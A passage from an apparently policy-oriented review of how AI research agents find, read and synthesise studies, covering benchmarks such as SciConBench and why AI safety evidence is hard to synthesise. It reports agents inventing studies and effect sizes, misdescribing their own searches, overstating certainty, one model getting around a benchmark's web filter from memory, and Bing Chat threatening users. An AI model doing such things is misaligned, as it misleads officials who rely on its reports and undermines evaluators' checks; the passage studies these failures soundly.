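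The correction to precision is fair because the human list was out of date. The correction to recall is more doubtful because it presumably counts the study whose PDF the system could not get, and an unread study contributes nothing to the result. With only seven studies in the comparison, counting that one raises recall by 14 percentage points.

The pooled estimates also differed. The system estimated that AI-written messages had an advantage of 0.143 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the published estimate was 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but by that standard a small disadvantage for AI-written messages would also count as similar to the published estimate. An official deciding whether to restrict AI-written political messages would read one result as a small advantage and the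 other as practically none. The missing studies may explain only part of the difference, since the system also included newer work and used 20 effect estimates instead of 11.

Failure to get the full text of papers is more common in larger reviews. Xue and colleagues ran their system, ReviewPilot, on two reviews of how people use language models. It tried to get every paper that passed screening from publishers, open-access archives and preprint servers. It failed to get 153 of about 980 papers (16%) in the review on human–computer interaction and 336 of 1,705 (20%) in the biomedical review. The team did not record how many of these were behind paywalls. The biomedical search was also limited to 1,000 records from each of three sources and returned the full 3,000, so it may have missed other relevant papers.

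ReviewPilot at least reports each failure to get a paper's PDF, so a researcher can add the missing file. Users can also let it assess a paper from the abstract, supplemented by web pages. It labels these assessments separately, but nobody has validated them yet. An ordinary research agent that fails to open an article may cite it after reading only the abstract, and the citation will look the same as any other.

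### What an abstract leaves out

*PARNESS* (2026) estimates that an abstract compresses a paper by a factor of 30 to 50. It also notes that some research systems are designed to read only the abstract, because their search service supplies nothing more. Authors write abstracts around the main result, so side findings, such as a harm in a few participants, are the details most likely to be left out.

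Relying on abstracts can also cause an agent to miss studies when it searches. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a search for the source of a claim about how slime mould cells respond to a chemical signal. When the search covered only abstracts, the right article ranked 54th because its abstract did not mention the finding, so an agent that opened only the top 20 results would have missed it. When the search also covered full texts, the article ranked first.

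Even when an agent has access to the "full text", it may receive only part of a paper. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for papers that could inspire new research, each request for a paper returned at most 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical paper. The limit for Open Deep Research in *MetaSyn* was 3,000 characters, or roughly one page. An official who sees in an activity log that an agent opened an article can't tell from that entry whether the agent got as far as the table of side effects.

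Abstracts may well be good enough for a general overview. *Affinage* (2026) presents a system that summarises what is known about individual genes, normally from abstracts. When its developers tried full texts, they could obtain only about 46% of the papers. The full texts yielded 16.2% more findings, and the reading step used about 15 times as many tokens, but an AI judge rated the resulting summaries no better. However, a comparison of overall quality is unlikely to detect one missing side finding, and for safety policy that finding may be the reason for commissioning the review.

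### Kinds of failure in finished reports

Thin evidence affects how a report is written. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in about 1,000 reports from research agents into 14 types, a scheme they call DEFT. Five language models proposed the types, and human experts refined them over three rounds. The reports answered 100 detailed research tasks, called FINDER, which come with 419 checklist items on what a good answer should contain.

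| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content that looks scholarly | 19.0% | A precise 20-year investment return for a private investor who does not publish one |
| Too little outside information | 16.3% | A review of research from 2016 to 2025 that relied mostly on papers from 2015 or earlier |
| Shallow analysis | 11.1% | A cost forecast that named its methods but did not explain how they worked |
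| No real checking of sources | 8.7% | A report that described its 24 references as cross-checked, although some links were dead and some papers were of a kind the user had excluded |
| Padding | 2.5% | The same UNESCO and OECD guidance in three different chapters |
| Poor use of sources in hand | 2.3% | A metro forecast built on a high-speed rail figure, despite citing a newer study of a metro line |

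The metro forecast is a clear case of shallow reading. Google's agent found, cited and discussed the more relevant study, but did not extract the wear rate that the forecast needed. In another report, OpenAI's agent used a third-party website to describe Apple's face recognition, although Apple had published its own technical paper.

Zhang and colleagues also found that reports with too little outside information tended to contain more invented content. This would be expected if the model fills gaps in its evidence with plausible text, though the correlation doesn't establish the cause. The shares need some caution because they are shares of failures, not of reports, and the agents date from 2025. The tasks also sometimes demanded things no search could supply, such as interviews with industry experts. Such demands encourage invention, so it may be rarer when an official asks an ordinary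 question.

### Why length and reference counts mislead

A long report with many references looks thorough, but neither number says much about coverage. In terms of the measures used earlier,

recall = (number of references × precision) / number of relevant studies that exist.

A reader can see how many references a report has, but not what share of the relevant studies it covers. Suppose one report has 40 references, 12 of them relevant, on a question with 60 relevant studies. It covers 20% of those studies. Another report has only 12 references, nine of them relevant, but its question has just 12 relevant studies, so it covers 75%.

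The number of references can also exceed the number of studies, because researchers often publish several articles about one trial. The 41 publications in the Cochrane review of breast reconstruction came from 35 studies. An agent that counts articles could present one trial as several independent confirmations.

Users can make the problem worse by asking for a set length or number of references. One FINDER task required at least 6,000 words and 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. An agent can meet both targets by repeating itself and citing marginal papers, regardless of how much evidence exists. A well-organised report isn't necessarily complete either. In *MetaSyn*, the two research agents scored about 4 out of 5 for structure but listed only five studies on average, while the single-prompt systems scored about 3 or less and listed 10 to 13.

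An official also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its search. Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, asked ChatGPT's agent to review studies of AI in dental implants. The agent reported, much as a systematic review would, that it had found 114 records and included 13. Two of the 13 did not exist, and the other 11 were fewer than half of the 23 eligible studies that two human reviewers found. The agent still scored 88.7% for accuracy because it left out many irrelevant records.

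## Wrong and overconfident conclusions

An agent can find the right studies, read them in full and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a few small, flawed hospital trials suggest that bed alarms may reduce falls among patients over 80. If the agent writes "bed alarms increase falls among patients over 80", its conclusion is false. If it writes "bed alarms may reduce falls among patients", its conclusion is too broad, because nobody under 80 took part. If it writes "bed alarms reduce falls among patients over 80", its conclusion is more certain than the trials justify.

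An official can refute a false conclusion by reading the trials. A conclusion that is too broad or too certain is harder to challenge, because it may turn out to be true and can accurately cite a real trial. It can still change a decision. For example, a ministry may make alarms compulsory if it reads that they "reduce" harm, but might pay for a better trial first if it reads that they "may reduce" harm.

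### Certainty of evidence and calibration

Under the GRADE scheme, reviewers rate the certainty of a body of studies, and a set of randomised trials starts with a high rating. Reviewers lower it if the trials are at risk of bias, disagree with one another, give imprecise estimates, differ from the situation in question, or seem to be missing unpublished results. Cochrane reviewers usually show the rating in their wording. A treatment "reduces" falls if certainty is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate and "may reduce" them if it is low. If certainty is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain. An agent that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" raises the apparent certainty from low to high.

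Calibration describes a writer's statements. A writer is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(statement is true | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Suppose readers take a report's 30 firm conclusions to be 95% certain and its ten hedged ones to be 60% certain. If 21 of the firm conclusions (70%) and six of the hedged ones (60%) are true, the hedged ones are well calibrated, but the firm ones are overconfident by 25 percentage points. The average gap across all 40 conclusions is 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 0, or about 19 points.

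A well-calibrated writer describes weak evidence as weak. Agents rarely attach probabilities to their conclusions, so researchers usually compare an agent's wording with that of an expert review. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the DASH diet, which is meant to lower blood pressure. Cochrane's reviewers found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. They rated the certainty low to very low because the trials were small, short and at high risk of bias. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the diet reduced both cardiovascular risk factors and disease more than usual eating did. Trials can measure a risk factor such as blood pressure within months, but heart attacks take years to accumulate, so the evidence can be good for risk factors and poor for disease.

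### How SciConBench works

The DASH answer comes from tests on SciConBench, a Princeton-led benchmark that had 9,214 questions by October 2026. A language model writes each question from the stated objectives of one Cochrane review, and the reviewers' conclusion serves as the reference answer. Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews in their main test, all published after January 2025, when the training data of the most recent model tested ended.

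Each system had to answer in one paragraph. The instructions told it to give more weight to better evidence and to state explicitly where the evidence was limited, poor or inconsistent. GPT-5.1 then split the paragraph into single facts, so that "the drug reduces pain and nausea" would become two. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each fact with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, and labelled it supported, not supported or contradicted. The scores are

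precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the paragraph covers.

If an answer contains 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts two, its precision is 15/30 × (1 − 2/30), or 0.47. If the answer covers four of the reviewers' ten facts, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.43.

Cochrane publishes its conclusions online, so an agent with open web access can copy the answer. In a clean-room evaluation, the agent cannot open the published review. SciConBench places a filter between the agent and the web. The filter removes search results that are dated after the review or have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings. It also removes pages that are on Cochrane's sites or that mention Cochrane or the review's title. In a check of 150 search and browsing tool outputs, the filter removed every copy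 of the reference reviews and about 97% of everything it should have removed.

The team also had to close one gap during testing, after DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a review's identifier from memory and used it to request the article directly from a database.

### What the agents scored

The first eight systems did poorly even with open access.

| System | F1, open web | F1, clean room | Clean-room answers with a contradiction |
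|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.508 | 0.337 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 0.427 | 0.315 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 73.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research (100 questions) | 0.351 | 0.237 | 62.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.220 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 | 61.2% |
| DR Tulu | 0.175 | 0.145 | 44.8% |

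Every system scored 0.020 to 0.172 lower in the clean room. Much of the open-web performance therefore seems to have come from finding the published answer, despite instructions not to use Cochrane reviews.

Without the review, searching did little to improve the models' scores. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.239 with no tools, and both did worse in the clean room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.291 to 0.297. One possible reason is that many Cochrane reviews update earlier versions, whose conclusions the models may have learned in training.

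The SciConBench dashboard describes monthly tests of the latest model from each of seven laboratories. In the September 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, and the other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores come from a different set of 185 reviews, so they are not strictly comparable with the first results. However, Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the earlier questions and 0.323 on the newer set, so the two sets seem about equally hard and GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement on the earlier best score is probably real. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the seven models (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), which means it covered more of the reviewers' facts but also added many claims that the reviews did not support.

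Contradictions were uncommon among single facts. Across the first eight systems and all their settings, 3.6% to 8.4% of facts contradicted the review. But an answer contains many facts, and between 44.8% and 84.0% of answers contained at least one contradiction. If each of *n* facts independently had a chance *c* of contradicting the review, then

share of answers with a contradiction = 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

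GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per clean-room answer, and 4.5% of them contradicted the review. If contradictions occurred independently, about 91% of its answers would contain at least one. The actual share was 80.6%, probably because contradictions cluster in the same answers. DR Tulu had the lowest F1 but also the lowest share of answers with a contradiction, largely because it wrote only 16 facts per answer. This share is therefore a poor way to rank agents, but officials can use it to see that an answer from most of these systems probably contains at least one contradiction.

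The doctors who checked the scoring were instructed to count a statement as contradicted if it overstated the review or generalised beyond it. The figures may therefore combine false conclusions with some that are too broad or too certain.

### Where the errors arose

Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of the systems' work to find out where the errors came from. Eighteen showed failures in synthesis and six showed failures in finding or choosing sources, so at least four showed both. Some systems turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment worked, even when they had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. Twenty logs are too few to estimate how common each error is, but they suggest that better search alone would not fix most of the answers.

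The team also examined 30 answers and found some that got the direction of an effect wrong. For example, o3 Deep Research wrote that early surgery for bleeding in the brain brought no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The two statements differ less than they seem to, since a result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a benefit, but a hospital regulator would take very different advice from them.

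Some answers made the opposite error, describing evidence of high or moderate certainty as low-certainty. An instruction to sound more cautious could make this worse. An official who reads that the evidence for a vaccine is weak, when reviewers rated its certainty as high, may delay a measure that works.

### How far to trust the scores

Judging whether a review supports a fact is difficult even for doctors. Two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 for precision and 0.66 for recall. In one case, they disagreed about whether a passage on higher doses of stroke rehabilitation supported a claim about *additional* rehabilitation.

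The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the doctors about as often as the doctors did with each other. But the team chose this judge from 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings by testing them on the same small set of labelled facts, which tends to inflate the winner's score. The winner scored 0.84 for precision labels. Changing only its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, lowered this to 0.74 or 0.73. The same judge scored every system, so large differences between systems are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

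A true fact also lowers an agent's precision if the review's summary doesn't mention it. In the clean room, 45.0% of the facts from o3 Deep Research were supported, 6.3% were contradicted and 48.7% were neither. If every fact in the last group were true and relevant, counting them as correct would raise precision from 0.44 to about 0.88, but recall would stay at 0.34 and F1 would be only about 0.49. The penalty for extra facts therefore explains part of the low score, but the agent also left out about two-thirds of the reviewers' conclusions.

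Some of those omissions might be reasonable choices, but the benchmark has no independent human baseline to show how many. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the team submitted them as answers, so the scoring process loses little information. However, a second group of experts might stress different outcomes and score well below 0.95. Without such a group, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.41 and 0.95 reflects poor work by the agent.

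Blocking the published review is fair for some purposes, but not when an official has a question that Cochrane has already answered. The official should then read the review, and an agent that finds it has succeeded. The open-web score better reflects that situation, although the instruction to avoid Cochrane reviews may have lowered it. The team also tested three consumer products without that instruction or the filter. OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, scored 0.522, Google's AI Overview 0.384 and its AI Mode 0.361. At least half of each product's answers contradicted the published review on at least one point.

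The clean-room score is more relevant when nobody has reviewed the question yet, which is when an official has most reason to commission a synthesis. But the score is imperfect, because the filter can remove a useful article just for mentioning Cochrane and sometimes misses older versions of a review that have a different title. The team could not use its own filter on Perplexity's systems, so it relied on a date limit and a list of up to 20 blocked addresses.

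### When the model already has the studies

Another way to isolate the final step is to give a model the studies and ask only for the conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025; appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) tested 24 models this way on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the models received the abstracts or full texts of the relevant studies and had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were insufficient data.

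The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer that looked plausible. Their accuracy also rose with the GRADE rating of the evidence. These two findings overlap, since reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is very weak. A longer prompt that told the models to grade each study's design did not remove the pattern, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points.

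One question that every model got wrong was whether testing pupils and staff daily after contact with a coronavirus case, instead of sending them home for ten days, changed the number of infections. Cochrane's reviewers called the effect uncertain because about a fifth of the schools in the only relevant trial had no data on staff tests, and because the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing an interval that ran from 25% fewer infections to 22% more and covered only infections with symptoms. That answer would justify ending isolation for school contacts, although the evidence doesn't rule out that infections would rise by a fifth.

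The models also did better when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. But DeepSeek V3 also labeled which answer each study supported, so the comparison is partly circular. The gap may only show that when the model misreads individual studies, it makes the same mistakes when it reads them together.

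These models date from 2024 and 2025, and laboratories have since replaced them. The models were also closer to human performance than their distance from 100% suggests. Three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions from the same material, spending about ten minutes on each, and matched Cochrane's reviewers 72% of the time on average. The reviewers had much longer and could consult full texts that neither the clinicians nor the models received.

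### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary overgeneralises when it extends a result to people, places or times that the study did not cover. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: a result about particular participants turned into a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective"; a past-tense finding put into the present tense; and a description turned into advice, as when "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

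Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o only for a summary, 65 of its 100 summaries contained one, and when they asked it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the models that allowed it. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so overgeneralisation is not inevitable.

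The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. If half of the expert summaries contained one, for example, 83% of the models' summaries would, which is about 1.7 times as many rather than 4.85 times.

The measure is strict. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a broader claim, though a Cochrane reviewer would also write "reduces" if the evidence were strong enough. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether statements went beyond the original, not whether the broader statements were justified. Going beyond the original is still a fault when someone has asked for a summary of one study. Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last summaries in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

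An agent can also become overconfident by reading only a paper's abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where authors usually put their reservations. The test covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. But agents often cannot open the full text, so an agent may accurately report what it read and still sound too certain.

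Abstracts in some fields may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in abstracts on machine learning and language technology became 22.8% less common after researchers began using language models, while assertive wording stayed about as common. The drop is consistent with AI writing tools removing qualifications, although the timing alone does not prove it. If the tools are responsible, some qualifications could be lost when researchers use them to polish an abstract, and more when an agent summarises it.

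### Correct judgements and misleading reports

A model may judge the evidence correctly and still report it badly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested this by asking models whether anyone had already studied a given question, which officials also ask. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, published after the models' training, and blocked access to the papers that answered them. Each model ran its own search and wrote an ordinary answer. In a separate session, it received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no.

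In yes-or-no judgements, GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly stated this. Across all six systems, the gap between the two rates ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. Most ordinary answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it. A model that always answered "unstudied" would also have done well on these 40 questions, but the yes-or-no judgements were right 89% to 99% of the time on other questions, including some that researchers had already answered.

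The models also exaggerated what their cited papers covered. Zyskind checked 43 claims that a paper fully or almost fully answered the question, and 34 were wrong. When the models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims, so most of the errors did not come from an inability to understand the papers.

Across 22 models that received identical papers, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to make more accurate judgements (a correlation of 0.65) but also to have larger gaps between what they judged and what they reported (0.81). An official who asks an agent whether anyone has tested a safety measure on children might read that researchers have "substantially" studied it, and could then decide not to fund the missing trial.

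Two AI models labelled the answers, using a strict standard for whether an answer plainly said that a question was open. An answer failed if it called the question open but overstated what earlier work had done, even though a careful reader might have understood it. Other AI models that read the answers usually recognised that the question was still open, but there is no comparable test with officials.

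Zyskind also tried building the answer from a template that opened with the model's own yes-or-no judgement and used its separate checks of the papers. With this template, the share of plain statements from GPT-6-Astra rose from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to state their judgement first helped much less. In a test where all six systems had the same papers, the instruction raised the share of plain statements from 52% to only 63%, because the text that followed the judgement still made the question sound partly answered.

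### Why models may favour confident answers

Some scoring rules reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from a guess and nothing from abstaining, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

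*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

The guessing rate measures this behaviour by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the remaining 40 wrong, while the second gets four wrong and abstains on 36. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their guessing rates are 100% and 10%. An official would have reason to prefer the second model, but a laboratory that compares the two by accuracy alone would not. In SciConBench's September 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on five of 185 questions, and the team left those questions out of its score.

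Training on human ratings may have a similar effect. Developers ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If raters like firm answers and cannot check the evidence, the model learns to sound firm even when the evidence is weak. Polzak and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of training made models' wording more overconfident. This explanation for research agents' errors is conjecture, because none of these tests compared the same agent before and after such training.

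Models may also give scientific claims too much credit. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions and broad generalisations more highly than laypeople or experts did. It suggests that this could explain why models write such generalisations so often, and that training models to trust scientific sources might contribute, but both explanations are conjecture. It also notes that the higher ratings may sometimes be justified, since a model has access to more of the literature than one person does.

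User expectations could add to the problem. An official who asks "Does this measure work?" usually wants a yes or a no, and may be less satisfied to read that nobody knows. If the official then gives the report a low rating or chooses another product, the developer learns to avoid such answers. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it with officials and research agents.

A preference for confidence cannot explain all the errors, however. GPT-6-Astra hedged on questions it had correctly judged to be unstudied, and some agents in SciConBench described strong evidence as weak. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's agent gave overconfident answers to only about 15% of debate questions. Training may instead reward answers that sound balanced and well informed, which would favour hedging in some places and firmness in others. A developer could test these explanations by training two copies of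 one agent, each on a different group's ratings of the same reports, and showing the experts' certainty ratings to only one group.

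## Why evidence on AI safety is harder to synthesise

Most measurements of research agents' error rates so far come from medicine. Cochrane reviews supplied the questions for SciConBench and several other tests, and the studies of missed trials and retracted papers also used health research. An official preparing AI policy can rely on those rates only if AI safety research resembles medical research in the ways that affect them. Several differences between the fields probably make an agent's work harder in AI safety, and a few make it easier.

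### Few reviews to check an agent against

Researchers could measure how often agents contradict medical experts because thousands of expert conclusions already existed. AI safety seems to have no comparable collection. The nearest test is *TaxoBench*, in which the best agent found about a fifth of the papers that experts had cited in surveys of language-model research. That figure measures only recall, and most of the surveys covered how models work, not policy.

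New reviews have also become harder to publish quickly. In late 2025 the preprint server arXiv, which carries much of the research on AI, stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that arXiv did this because of low-effort articles written with language models. According to The Decoder, a news site, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change may improve the reviews that do appear, but peer review can take months.

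This shortage should make missing studies more common, because an agent has no good reference list to borrow, and harder to notice, because nobody has a trusted list to check for omissions. No study seems to have measured either effect for a question about AI safety. The shortage also makes SciConBench's clean-room scores a better guide than its open-web scores, because an agent will seldom find a published review to copy.

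The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing the field has to a standard synthesis. Governments started the series after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025. It came out in February 2026 and makes no policy recommendations.

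This process produces an expert assessment rather than a systematic review. The report's account of its process covers who wrote and checked the text, but gives no search strategy or rules for including studies. Neither that account nor the acknowledgements mention any use of AI tools, though the acknowledgements thank a named person for help with quality control and formatting of citations. This omission is weak evidence about what the writers did, since people often use such tools without recording it. A benchmark based on the report could test whether an agent reaches the experts' conclusions, but not whether it found all the relevant studies.

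### Grey literature and arXiv's limit on submissions

A medical reviewer can search MEDLINE and receive every record that matches. Evidence on AI safety is scattered across preprints, government reports, blog posts and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 alone, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. No single database covers all this, so an agent depends on web search, which should make search ranking bias worse than in medicine. Nobody seems to have compared an agent's chance of finding a system card with its chance of finding a journal article. Access is easier than in medicine because preprints and system cards are usually free, so an agent has less reason to read only the abstract.

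The number of research papers is growing fast. Monthly arXiv submissions across all subjects more than doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In arXiv's AI category, submissions grew more than sixfold in the last two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, describes it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, practical limits on writing speed meant that volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who went well beyond them. Submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

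arXiv permits authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. But it has seen more thin papers of narrow scope, more dense AI-written ones and more "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

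Total submissions to arXiv kept rising despite its cap on submissions per author. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. A cap on each author does little to limit the total, which also depends on how many people submit. Avasthi objects to the cap in principle, arguing that it ties the pace at which science enters the record to moderators' spare time, even though AI lets some researchers get from a question to a result in days.

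The growth in the number of papers makes synthesis harder, whatever happens to the cap. If the number of relevant papers doubles and an agent finds no more than before, the share it finds halves. When researchers split one study across several papers, an agent is also more likely to count that study more than once. Published evaluations have not measured how much either effect matters for AI safety.

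### Findings that expire

Studies are usually pooled because more data give a better estimate of one quantity. This works for a drug, which is the same molecule in 2026 as it was in 2015, but a new AI model may behave quite differently from the last one. Suppose four studies, one for each generation of a model, find that a certain attack gets past its safeguards in 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of attempts. The average is 32.5%, which is not the rate for any of the four models and is more than three times the 10% rate for the model people now use.

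The International AI Safety Report has aged quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, a figure that is now far out of date. They also judged that current systems were not capable of escaping human control, although models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. By July, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), described capabilities and behaviour that undermine control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Both can be right, since an obstacle to testing is an early warning and not yet a loss of control, but an official who read only the first would be less worried than one who read both.

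An agent could accurately quote a February finding in December and still mislead its reader, if the models tested have since been superseded. The resulting conclusion would probably be wrong or too firm. This is much like citing a retracted paper, except that outdated findings carry no notice. Language models' preference for highly cited papers should make the problem worse, because citations take time to accumulate. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents present results from superseded models as current.

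An agent's speed is an advantage because a conventional review that takes over a year would describe models that most people had stopped using. An official can rerun an agent's search every month, but the report will be useful only if it gives the model version and date for each result.

### One term with two meanings

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as disruption to the labour market. The report notes in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses the same term for risks from general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". An official who asks an agent how to reduce systemic risk could therefore receive findings about jobs to support a legal duty that concerns a different kind of risk, and clicking on the links would not reveal the mistake.

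Inconsistent terminology should increase both unsupported citations and missing studies, because a search can miss papers that use a different word for the same thing. Only the second effect has been measured close to AI safety, where the search in *The Illusion of Replacement* missed one in seven known papers. Medical databases reduce the problem by tagging articles with a fixed vocabulary of subject headings, but an agent searching the web for AI safety research has no such tags to use.

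### Results that nobody has repeated

Medical reviewers often have several trials that made nearly the same comparison. Studies of AI systems more often differ in the task, the models and even the definition of what they measure.

Research on whether models favour their own work illustrates the difficulty. Early studies found that they do, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains that these studies could not fully separate favouritism from quality, since a model might rate its own answers highly because they were better. Later researchers tried to control for quality by using other models as judges.

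*Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the labels on cybersecurity plans so that, for example, ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name and Claude's carried Gemini's. Across 108 comparisons, the four models that scored the plans did not, on average, give higher marks to plans carrying their own names. Different models could still have opposite biases that cancel out in the average. The swap also tested only for bias towards a name, which is different from bias towards a familiar style of writing.

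None of these studies simply replicates another. An agent may write that models prefer their own output if it opens an early study first, or that they don't if it opens the label test first. Either claim would be overconfident. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues on the order of search results make it plausible that reading order would affect the agent's conclusion, but they did not use AI safety questions.

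### Evidence from companies with a stake in it

Drug companies test their own products, as AI developers do, but medical reviewers can search trial registers for studies whose results were never reported. There seems to be no general register of safety tests for AI models, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold information.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Such a report would have helped other researchers, but no search will find one. If companies are more willing to publish reassuring results than worrying ones, the public evidence will be skewed towards reassurance before an agent starts searching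 it.

The size of that tilt is unknown, because measuring it would require the unpublished results. Outside tests can still show where a company's account is incomplete. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent system cards for Anthropic's Claude models report high honesty overall, with some exceptions. The paper's own tests found that the same models let their values influence their answers, mostly without telling the user. The two sets of results come from different tests and don't directly contradict each other, but an agent that read only the system cards would give an official an incomplete picture.

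### Whether an agent favours its own developer

The company that built the research agent may also be the subject of the question. An official might ask an OpenAI product about incidents at OpenAI, or a Claude model whether Anthropic's safety commitments are adequate. Researchers have tested models for bias about their own developers, but they do not seem to have tested complete research agents that search the web.

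In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) registered their method in advance, then tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of prompt, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

Some models are kinder to everyone, and some stories are worse than others, so a simple comparison of averages would mislead. The analysis therefore used the equation

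*Y* = μ + model + story + judge + prompt ± θ/2 + error,

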